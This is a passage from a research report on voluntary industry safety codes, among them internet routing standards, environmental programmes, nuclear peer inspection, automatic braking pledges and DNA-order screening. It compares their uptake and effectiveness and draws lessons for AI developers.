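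Most MANRS members do what they promised. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) checked members' behaviour against public routing data from May 2022 and found that over 95% met the registration rule and over 83% met the filtering rule. *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023) reported that 85% met both in November 2022. The registration rule is easier to satisfy than RPKI because members may use an older type of database without cryptographic signatures.

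These are high rates for a code with no rigorous enforcement. The Internet Society, which then ran MANRS, sent members private reports on their performance and declined to name those that fell short. Members were also more likely than other networks to follow the code's practices. An editor's note to Madory and Snijders's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) put route-record coverage among members at 71%, when the global figure had just passed 50%. As with the 33/50 programme, self-selection may explain much of the difference.

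The threat of regulation may also have contributed. MANRS tells its members that its community ["has eased regulatory pressure"](#) in the United States and the European Union.

The claim comes from MANRS itself, and the evidence is mixed. Du and colleagues report that uncertainty about whether the code was working had prompted US regulators to ask whether the government should intervene. A voluntary code may do less to prevent a law if outsiders can't see who follows it.

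### Blocking forged sender addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, which attackers can forge to hide the source of traffic they use to flood a victim. A network can stop its own users from doing this by blocking outgoing packets whose sender address doesn't belong to the network, a practice called source address validation. The network pays for the filter, but all of the direct benefit goes to other networks.

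Measured uptake of blocking forged packets is fairly high, though this ought to be the hardest kind of precaution to spread. The Spoofer project recruits volunteers to run a program that tries to send forged packets from their networks. In the year to August 2019, at most three quarters of the networks tested blocked them, according to *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie et al., 2019). The internet's standards body had recommended the practice 19 years earlier. Volunteers may use better-run networks than average, in which case the true rate would be lower.

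The same study tested for a filter that protects the network that installs it, by blocking incoming packets falsely labeled as coming from inside that network. At least two thirds of networks lacked this filter, making it much less common than the filter on outgoing traffic, which protects other networks. Publicity may be part of the reason, since campaigns such as MANRS have concentrated on outgoing traffic.

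The MANRS code makes this precaution optional for internet providers. Members have a good record on the compulsory rules, but Du and colleagues note that the 2019 study found no evidence that they were more likely than non-members to take this optional step.

### Opt-in multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Users spend a few extra seconds at some logins and risk being locked out if they lose the phone. They also get most of the benefit, although it protects their contacts too, since a thief can use a stolen account to deceive them. Multi-factor login is therefore not a costly precaution in the full sense, but its adoption helps to show how widely people will use a security measure out of self-interest alone.

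Few consumers turn on two-factor authentication when it is optional. Twitter reported that 2.3% of active accounts had it enabled in the second half of 2020, and 2.6% a year later, eight years after the company introduced it. A Google engineer told a security conference in January 2018 that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, though it had been available since 2011.

Adoption was somewhat higher in workplaces. Microsoft reported that 11% of its business accounts used multi-factor login in January 2020, and that 22% of customers of its workplace login service had strong protection in December 2021. The two figures may have different denominators, so adoption may not have doubled. Employers can require staff to use a second factor, so some of these users had no choice.

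Microsoft also found that more than 99.9% of the compromised accounts it saw had no second factor, so a weak benefit does not explain the low uptake. Many users may have thought an attack unlikely or never looked at the setting. All of these figures are several years old and describe second-factor login as an option rather than a default.

### A certificate and a pledge

The UK government launched the Cyber Essentials certificate in 2014. To earn it, an organisation must have five basic protections, including firewalls, prompt software updates and defences against malicious software. The organisation pays a fee and covers any improvements it has to make. It gets most of the protection itself, but its customers and suppliers also become safer.

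In the UK government's 2024 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, about 3% of businesses said they followed Cyber Essentials, ten years after its launch. Only about 12% had heard of the scheme, and roughly one in four of those followed it, so lack of awareness explains much of the low rate. Some government contracts require the certificate, so the 3% includes firms with a commercial reason to apply.

Certified organisations seem to have better security. The government has cited insurance data in which organisations with the scheme's controls made 92% fewer claims, though self-selection probably accounts for part of that difference.

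Software makers that sign the Secure by Design pledge pay for security changes that mostly protect their customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched the pledge in May 2024 with 68 signatories, and more than 250 companies had signed by early 2025. They promised to work towards seven goals within a year, such as wider use of multi-factor login and fewer default passwords.

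The pledge has no meaningful uptake rate because there is no agreed count of the companies that could have signed. Evidence of progress comes mainly from signatories' own reports. The agency did not require signatories to undergo independent checks, so the number of signatories doesn't show how many companies followed through.

### Does protecting the adopter raise uptake?

The table compares the standards at the latest date with a usable figure. Ages run from the standard's introduction to the date of measurement.

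| Standard | Stage | Uptake | Age in years | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC signing | Implementing | 7% of domains (2025) | About 20 | Visitors, and partly the owner |
| DNSSEC checking | Implementing | 36% of users (2025) | About 20 | The provider's customers |
| Route records | Implementing | 49% of address holders (2025); 67% of IPv4 routes (2026) | 13–14 | Adopter |
| Enforcing route records | Implementing | 5% of networks by their own action (2025–26) | 13–14 | Others |
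| MANRS | Pledging | About 2% of networks (2026) | 12 | Others |
| Blocking forged outgoing packets | Implementing | At most 75% of tested networks (2019) | 19 | Others |
| Twitter multi-factor login | Implementing | 2.6% of active accounts (2021) | 8 | Adopter |
| Google multi-factor login | Implementing | Under 10% of active accounts (2018) | 7 | Adopter |
| Microsoft multi-factor login | Implementing | 22% of workplace customers (2021) | About 8 | Adopter |
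| Cyber Essentials | Implementing | About 3% of UK businesses (2024) | 10 | Adopter |
| Secure by Design | Pledging | Over 250 companies; no rate (2025) | Under 1 | Customers |

Standards that protect the adopter are not clearly adopted more widely than standards that mainly protect others. Adoption rates range from 2.6% to 67% for the first group and from about 2% to 75% for the second. An average for each group would mean little because there are so few standards and their rates are calculated from such different denominators.

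Comparisons within one technology are more informative, since the adopters are similar. RPKI fits the self-interest theory, because many more organisations publish records for their own addresses than enforce other people's. But enforcement is also harder and riskier, which may explain the gap as much as who benefits does. The clearest exception to the theory is the filtering of forged packets, because more networks filter those that harm others than those that harm themselves. Multi-factor login and Cyber Essentials are also exceptions, because they protect the adopter but still have low uptake.

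The number of separate decisions that adoption requires seems to matter at least as much. The fastest increases came when one registry, hosting company or provider acted for thousands of others, as in China, Ghana and the .org domains. Where each organisation had to decide for itself and then do ongoing work, uptake was often between 2% and 7%, even after ten years or more. DNSSEC signing, enforcement of route records, MANRS and Cyber Essentials all fall in that range.

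That range is a low starting estimate for adoption of a safeguard that every small AI developer would have to set up alone. It may be too low for them, because it partly reflects the many domain owners and small businesses that have no security staff and have never heard of the standard. Route records show that adoption can be much higher when a precaution is cheap, carries little risk and protects the organisation that takes it.

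## How many firms join voluntary industry codes, and do members behave better?

Environmental programmes have long records of what members did after joining, which the internet standards mostly lack. Since 1987, larger US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government every year, whether or not they belong to a programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members. Coglianese and Nash put the number of programmes at perhaps 200 in the United States and over 300 in the European Union.

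A programme with many members may still change little, so membership and effect need separate figures.

### Who joined the 33/50 programme

In its final record of the 33/50 programme, EPA (1999) counted 10,167 companies whose facilities had reported on at least one of the 17 target chemicals. The agency invited about 7,500 of them and 1,294 joined. That is 13% of eligible companies, or 17% of those invited. (Harrison's account treats the 13% as the share of companies contacted, which slightly understates the response.)

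The members had produced over 60% of all releases in 1988, the programme's baseline year. The EPA approached the largest polluters first and followed up with them most often, and their response was very different from everyone else's:

| Companies | Number | Joined | Share that joined | Releases in 1988, million pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest polluters, invited March 1991 | 509 | 328 | 64% | 993 |
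| Others invited in July 1991 | 4,534 | 819 | 18% | 367 |
| Invited between 1992 and 1994 | 2,512 | 140 | 6% | 45 |
| Never invited | 2,612 | 7 | 0.3% | 89 |

The 328 large companies that joined made up 3% of eligible companies but 54% of releases. The other 966 members added only 8%.

Being invited by the EPA seems to have made companies more likely to join. Hardly any of the companies it never invited joined, even though they released about twice as much on average as those it invited between 1992 and 1994. But they also had less time to join, because they first appeared in the agency's records late in the programme. Recruitment is also expensive. Coglianese and Nash report that the EPA spent about $352 million in 2006 on advertising, recruiting for and running its voluntary programmes.

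Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, also found that large firms with the greatest toxic releases were the most likely to join. They attributed differences in participation between industries to customer demand. Innes and Sam (2008) found that firms in states with more environmentalists were more likely to join.

According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, the pledges were not legally enforceable. Even so, 593 of the 779 members whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988 releases met or exceeded them. The 1,294 members were 13% of eligible companies, so 8% of eligible companies made a measurable pledge and 6% kept one.

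The 186 companies that missed their targets had promised to cut releases by about half but cut them by 14%. Companies outside the programme cut theirs by 40% over the same seven years. Because the 186 were selected for missing their targets, their results were bound to be poor, but the comparison shows that firms can pledge cuts and still do less than competitors that made no pledge.

Many of the successful pledges were also easier to meet than they appear. Companies set their own targets and could count every reduction since 1988, even though the first invitations went out in 1991. By 1990, the 779 companies had already cut 164 million pounds, or 44% of the total they later pledged.

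### Did 33/50 reduce pollution?

Researchers disagree about whether the programme caused any of these cuts. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, cite studies on both sides. Khanna and Damon (1999) and Innes and Sam found that the programme reduced pollution, but Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, found no such improvement among participants.

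Much of the dispute is about what members would have done anyway. Before the programme began, members were already cutting their releases by 10.8% a year, against 3.6% for non-members. Between 1990 and 1995, the rates were 14.6% and 8.5%, as calculated from the EPA's totals. Members' annual rate of reduction therefore rose by about 4 percentage points and non-members' by about 5, which suggests the programme had no effect. Comparing only the 1990–1995 rates would instead suggest a large effect.

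A statistical model can give either answer, depending on how it treats this general decline. Vidovic and colleagues warn against crediting a programme with a general fall in emissions, and cite a 2007 study by Vidovic and Khanna. They also list that study among those that found 33/50 ineffective.

Self-selection is harder to remove. One method is to find a factor that makes firms more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect their pollution, and then check whether firms more exposed to that factor pollute less. Few factors meet both conditions. For instance, the number of environmentalists in a state predicts joining, but environmentalists may also press firms to cut pollution outside any programme. Studies that choose different factors can therefore reach different results from the same data.

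Researchers also differ over whom to count as a participant. A company could join without involving all of its factories, so Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied participation factory by factory, only within companies that had joined. Vidovic and colleagues also count this study among those that found no benefit.

Two of the 17 target chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States was phasing out their production under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Without those two, releases of the target chemicals fell by 40% between 1990 and 1995 instead of 47%, which is still more than the 25% fall for chemicals outside the programme. However, the 33/50 totals left out chemicals that factories sent away for recycling, so a factory could improve its figures by recycling more without using less.

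In *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, McGuire, Hoang and Prakash looked at what factories did instead of how much they released. They found that the programme could increase efforts to prevent pollution and efforts to deal with it afterwards, and that the latter continued to spread after the programme ended. They also warn that a programme focused on pollution totals can lead firms to favour the less desirable methods. These findings make it unlikely that 33/50 had no effect, but its effect on pollution was probably much smaller than the gap between members and non-members.

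### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry created Responsible Care for itself, unlike 33/50, which the EPA ran. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Companies that wanted the association's lobbying and advice had to accept the code, so membership is an imperfect measure of willingness to take precautions.

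The code had six parts and over 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much to reduce and how. A company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

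King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Roughly one in ten of these firms belonged to the Responsible Care code, 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities. Membership has grown little since. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* puts it at more than 150 companies in 2023.

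To compare firms fairly, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and type of product. They counted a facility as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as were large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals, and firms whose names or brands business students recognised. Club theory predicts this pattern, because these firms have the most to gain from a better reputation.

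Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a second method, which compares each firm with itself over time. Its estimate depended only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it was unlikely to detect a modest effect in either direction. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

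Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly. They followed 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they predicted the firm's membership partly from conditions at the firm's other plants. For example, if local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole. Dow's Louisiana plant is then more likely to be covered, but the pressure in New Jersey does not itself reduce pollution in Louisiana.

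In a simple comparison, members' plants produced roughly 20% more pollution per employee than similar plants outside the code. After correcting for which firms chose to join, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Most of the original gap therefore arose because firms that found it hard to cut pollution were more likely to join. The code's effect on pollution per employee was likely between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase.

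The final version of the study, published in 2013, was less favorable to the code. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its own by 4% a year. The two versions differ enough that the size of any increase is uncertain, but neither found that the code reduced pollution on average.

### What outside certification changed

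Responsible Care later added the checks its critics had asked for. The association announced in 2002 that every member would need certification from independent auditors. It launched the system in 2005 and required all members to complete their audits by the end of 2007. Members must renew the certificate every three years.

This makes it possible to test what certification adds to an existing code. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019, published version) compared 821 chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. If certification worked, members' emissions should have fallen faster after 2005 relative to non-members' emissions. They found no statistically discernible effect, and this result held across several models.

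*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so this is weaker evidence than the result for emissions.

King gives a more favourable account in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He says the industry responded to his research by adding outside verification and a way to discipline members, and he cites later work in which members were more likely to have systems that reduced toxic waste. But that work appeared in 2005, before most of the audits could have taken place, so the studies with data up to 2010 are a better test.

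The result may have been disappointing partly because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions. Auditors of an AI developer's safety framework might likewise confirm that the developer ran every test it had promised to run, but not whether the tests or the safeguards were any good.

### ISO 14001 and reviews of many programmes

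ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has required outside audits from the start. Like Responsible Care, it covers a company's procedures but does not limit pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005) argue that it should help firms obey environmental law because audits discourage deliberate violations and the required procedures uncover violations that managers didn't know about.

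The evidence for ISO 14001 is better than the evidence for Responsible Care. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which covers thousands of US manufacturing facilities, found that companies with better environmental records were more likely to adopt the standard, and that they improved further afterwards. Vidovic and colleagues report that Potoski and Prakash also found larger emission cuts at certified facilities. But a 2005 study by King and others found no association between certification and lower emissions, and some early favourable studies relied on questionnaires that the certified firms filled in themselves.

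Certification is associated with good results under ISO 14001 but changed nothing when Responsible Care introduced it, perhaps partly because different kinds of firms faced the audits. Firms that choose ISO 14001 know that an auditor will come, which should deter those that want only the label. Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that had joined under easier terms and had other reasons to stay in their trade association. If so, a certification requirement is useful partly because it keeps out insincere members.

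*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and also found that members improved their environmental performance more when the programme had more rigorous internal rules. A separate pooled analysis in *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment* concluded that differences in programme design help explain why two decades of studies had produced conflicting results.

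Selection may again explain part of that pattern. Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?*, pooled 127 studies of why firms join and found that strict programmes appeal particularly to highly visible and profitable firms. Those firms might have behaved well under a lax programme too. Strictness is therefore a more reliable guide to how well a programme's members behave than to what would happen if an existing code became stricter.

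The average effect across all programmes appears to be small. Coglianese and Nash conclude that even studies that find statistically clear benefits usually find minor ones. In a review of research, Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) found that mandatory rules typically have a strong positive effect on firms' environmental performance, while voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to improve it significantly.

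Good evidence is also scarce relative to the number of schemes. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 studies of labels for goods produced in an environmentally friendly way. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those 14 found a benefit.

### Could these comparisons miss a real effect?

Defenders of voluntary codes can argue that comparing members with non-members understates a code's effect if non-members improve because of it too. If a code leads members to cut pollution by 10%, and the publicity leads non-members to cut theirs by 8%, the comparison will show an effect of 2 percentage points, although the code has reduced the whole industry's pollution by at least 8%.

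Responsible Care could have produced such spillovers because it told members to check the environmental practices of their suppliers and customers and to offer training where necessary. It may also have drawn attention to the companies that stayed out. King and Lenox found that the industry improved faster after 1990 because non-members sped up, while members continued to improve at about their earlier pace. They suggest that the code may have helped non-members improve more than it helped members.

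The same figures could also have arisen because membership protected companies from public pressure, so that they could relax while other companies had to improve. New laws or the annual publication of each factory's releases could also have caused the acceleration. Separating these causes would require a comparison with a similar industry that had no code. The 33/50 figures are just as ambiguous, because the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals applied to non-members too. Coglianese and Nash regard spillovers from voluntary programmes as weak at best, and claiming a large hidden benefit would require better evidence than either programme provides.

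A code might also matter mainly because it makes a later law easier to pass. Companies that already follow a practice have less reason to oppose a law requiring it, and legislators can see that the practice is feasible. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. But this increase doesn't show that the code led to the laws. They might have come sooner without it, because voluntary programmes can reduce the demand for strict regulation, as they did in the experiments with voters and officials.

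Because these rules had spread, later membership figures are also weaker evidence of voluntary precaution. By the time outside certification began, most of what Responsible Care required was already compulsory, so a company that joined then was volunteering for much less than one that joined in 1990.

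## Where has voluntary adoption come close to complete?

In a few cases, nearly every firm in an industry, or firms with most of its market, adopted a costly precaution before any law required it. Four examples are automatic brakes in American cars, peer inspections of American nuclear plants, pressure vents on some of those plants' reactors, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Because these cases were chosen for their high uptake, they don't show how often voluntary precautions succeed. They can still help identify the conditions for success, as long as we also look for failures under the same conditions.

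### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision, which protects the people in the car and those it would have hit. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make AEB standard on virtually all new cars by the production year starting in September 2022 (IIHS, 2016). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, brokered the promise with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

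Each carmaker's target was to fit AEB to at least 95% of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds. Until it reached that target, it had to report its percentage every year, and IIHS and NHTSA published each company's results by name.

Progress was slow at first. Only four carmakers had made AEB standard on more than half of their 2017 models, according to NHTSA. A year later ten were fitting it to more than half of the vehicles they produced, as reported in NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. The annual reports then show carmakers reaching the target in this order:

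| Production year ending in August | Carmakers that newly met the target | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Volvo | 4 |
| 2020 | BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen | 10 |
| 2021 | Ford, Honda | 12 |
| 2022 | Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis | 15 |
| 2023 | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Porsche | 20 |

Several of the last five carmakers acted only when the deadline was close. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows that General Motors raised the share of its light-duty vehicles with automatic emergency braking from 73% to 98% in the final year, and Porsche from 70% to 96%. The carmakers supplied these figures, but anyone who buys a car can check whether it has the feature.

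Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was fairly cheap and had commercial value. NHTSA later estimated that meeting a much stricter standard would add about $23 per vehicle beyond the cost of the systems already fitted. IIHS found that AEB combined with a collision warning halved rear-end crashes, which gave insurers a reason to promote it. Both IIHS and *Consumer Reports* gave better ratings to cars with good systems, so carmakers could recover some of the cost through sales.

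The standard was also modest. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Carmakers only had to attest that their systems could do this. In 2023 NHTSA proposed requiring cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 mph and to stop for pedestrians at up to 40 mph, even in the dark.

NHTSA issued the final rule in May 2024. As amended, it requires AEB, pedestrian braking and collision warnings on all new light vehicles (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Carmakers had fully met a lenient voluntary standard but were much less willing to accept this stricter, compulsory one, and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal court to review it. The rule was due to apply from September 2029, but Harris, Cheatum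 and Brown report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left its future uncertain.

The voluntary target left gaps among heavier vehicles. Those between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds had a later deadline, and in 2023 General Motors had fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) to just 6% of its vehicles in that range. It made so few of them that it already met the 95% target for its whole fleet.

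### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated called for stricter regulation and also told the industry to set and police its own standards. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US nuclear operator became a member.

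Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. A third of each team were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing its findings.

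INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

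Other institutions gave these grades financial and legal weight. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, insures plants against damage and lost power. It charged less to sites with good grades and expected its customers to belong to INPO. A utility that left would have had to prove its oversight was equally good, and would probably have lost its cover. No utility ever tried this. Membership was therefore legally voluntary but also a gatekeeper requirement.

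INPO has no legal authority over utilities, according to the US General Accounting Office's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has that authority because it licenses the plants. Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, showed their combined power. INPO's inspectors had reported serious problems there from 1984 onwards, including operators asleep on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO criticized the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

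In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees argued that competing utilities agreed to this because they faced a danger from within the industry. Before 1979, each had run its plants largely in isolation. After the accident, they saw that one careless operator could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each had a stake in how the others behaved. Their position was close to that of the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model, except that the utilities could inspect one another.

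Devanney, a critic of the NRC, puts more weight on shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors must contribute to the compensation. In 1979, though, the contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor for each accident. That was small compared with what owners would have lost if the government had closed reactors across the country, so Rees's explanation seems stronger.

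INPO was not very expensive either. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or just under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors, while a reactor sells electricity worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Plants became safer by several measures. From the 1980s on, the industry greatly reduced emergency shutdowns and cut workers' collective radiation exposure by a factor of about six. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

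Secrecy is another drawback. INPO has argued that utilities would be less candid if it published its reports, but keeping them private means the public can't use them. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry privately.

Some of the conditions that helped INPO are unusual. Ellis, who ran it, listed a single accident that transformed the industry, limited competition between regional utilities, nearly identical technology and no trade secrets to protect. The oil spill commission expected an oil industry version to have more trouble, because oil companies use more varied technology and worry about revealing it to competitors. AI developers would also worry about revealing their technology, and they compete much more directly than the utilities did.

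### Hardened vents

The third precaution, the hardened vent, also comes from the nuclear industry, but here the regulator asked for it. A reactor's containment is a sealed structure that holds in radioactive material during an accident. The Mark I containment has only about a sixth the volume of the large containments at many other plants, so pressure can build up until the containment fails. A hardened vent is a strong pipe that releases the pressure through a safe outlet such as a stack. Some plants had only sheet-metal ducts, which NRC staff considered inadequate because they could burst inside the reactor building.

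In its 1989 letter *Installation of a Hardened Wetwell Vent*, the NRC told all owners of Mark I reactors that it "strongly encourages" them to install one. It estimated the cost at $750,000 per plant and expected the vent to make core melt about ten times less likely in one class of accident. Owners could decline, but the NRC would then analyse their plants individually and order a vent wherever the analysis justified it.

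The owners of five reactors, about a fifth of the Mark I fleet, declined to install the vents voluntarily. Taylor (1990) reported to the NRC's commissioners in *Mark I Containment Performance Improvement Program* that the agency sent these owners analyses in June 1990 that supported making the vents compulsory. The owners of four of the reactors, at Millstone, Dresden and Oyster Creek, asked to wait for a broader safety study. In August the NRC gave them two more weeks to volunteer, and all of them did. The owner of the fifth reactor, FitzPatrick, maintained that its existing vent was strong enough.

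By January 1995, every operating Mark I plant that had originally lacked a hardened vent had installed one, according to Taylor's *Final Status Report on the Mark I Containment Performance Improvement Program* (1995). The NRC never had to order the installations. Two reactors at Browns Ferry still lacked vents, but they were shut down, and their owner had promised to add vents before restarting them.

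The similar Mark II reactors give an idea of what would have happened without that pressure. Their containments are only about 25% larger, but the NRC left the question of vents to a separate study of each plant. *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*, the NRC's 2011 review after the Fukushima disaster, found hardened vents at all Mark I plants but at only three of the eight Mark II reactors. The comparison is imperfect because the NRC had also judged the need less urgent at the Mark II reactors.

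The Fukushima disaster also cast doubt on the vents themselves. Most of the plant's reactors were Mark I designs with hardened vents. When a tsunami cut off the power in March 2011, operators could not open the vents from the control room, because the valves needed electricity and compressed air. High radiation then made it hard to reach the valves and open them by hand. According to the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012), the delay kept operators from pumping in cooling water early on, which led to extensive core damage and hydrogen explosions.

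Many American vents had similar valves. In 1989 the NRC asked owners what it would cost to make the vents work without mains power, but its later guidance called this desirable rather than necessary. Owners therefore chose different designs, and in 2012 the NRC found "a wide variance" in how reliable the vents were. It ordered all Mark I and Mark II plants to have reliable vents by the end of 2016. For more than 15 years, a count of vents would have shown 100% adoption among operating Mark I plants, even though some vents might have failed in a long power cut.

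### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, and a few of these products could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Companies that screen orders compare each one with the DNA of known threats and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. They have to pay for software and expert reviewers and may lose impatient customers, while nearly all of the benefit goes to the public.

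In 2009 several large suppliers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world market. That is high coverage for a precaution that benefits the companies so little, but it may overstate the protection, because a customer whom a member turns away can try suppliers outside the consortium. Those suppliers may screen too, but they have made no common promise to do so.

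In an audit made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well screening worked. They found that 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that adequate screening should have stopped. Belonging to the consortium did not guarantee that a supplier would catch a risky order, so the 80% figure is the market share of suppliers that have promised to screen, whether or not their screening works.

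Governments have since moved towards compulsory screening, but slowly. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in early 2026 would require American suppliers to screen.

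### Shared traits, and a pledge that failed

The four cases compare as follows:

| | Automatic braking | INPO | Mark I vents | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms** | 20 carmakers | 26 utilities | Owners of 23 reactors | Dozens in the consortium, others outside |
| **Cost** | Low per car | About $1 million per reactor a year | About $750,000 per plant, once | Software, staff and some lost orders |
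| **Who could see non-compliance** | Everyone | Other utilities, the insurer and the regulator | The regulator | Hardly anyone without a test |
| **Regulatory threat** | Moderate, since the regulator brokered the pledge | Strong | Explicit | Weak at first |
| **Shared liability** | None | Some, by law | Some, by law | None |

(The number of Mark I reactors is from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*.)

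In three of the four cases, practically every firm adopted the precaution. In each of those, the cost was small compared with the firm's revenue, and someone with influence over the firm could see whether it had complied. DNA screening lacked both a strong regulatory threat and visible compliance, and it had the most non-participating firms and the worst test results. Shared liability was not essential, since carmakers are not liable for one another's crashes.

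There are only four cases here, all picked for their high uptake, so these traits might be just as common among failures. A pledge by European carmakers is a useful check because it had most of the same traits. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars by 25%, to 140 grams per kilometre, by 2008. About ten companies made nearly all the cars involved, and they were under heavy pressure. In *Beyond Voluntary*, Milor (2025) used the industry's own archives to show that European officials had threatened carmakers with a directive, tax penalties and even a ban on sales.

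ACEA, the European carmakers' association, missed its target of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Its members' new cars averaged 152.3 grams in 2008, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). The target was a 25% cut, which implies a starting point of about 187 grams, so the carmakers delivered roughly three quarters of the cut they had promised. Japanese and Korean carmakers, which had until 2009, came within 3 grams of the same target, though the financial crisis helped by changing what people bought. The European Union then replaced the pledge with a binding limit.

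The most important difference from the braking pledge was probably that no company had its own target. ACEA had promised an average for the whole industry and gave officials only combined figures, so nobody outside could tell which carmakers were falling behind. This was deliberate, because Porsche's cars emitted 76% more than those of the French group PSA and the companies could not agree on how to divide the work. Milor found that PSA objected even to an internal document listing progress by company, because it might lead to individual companies being monitored.

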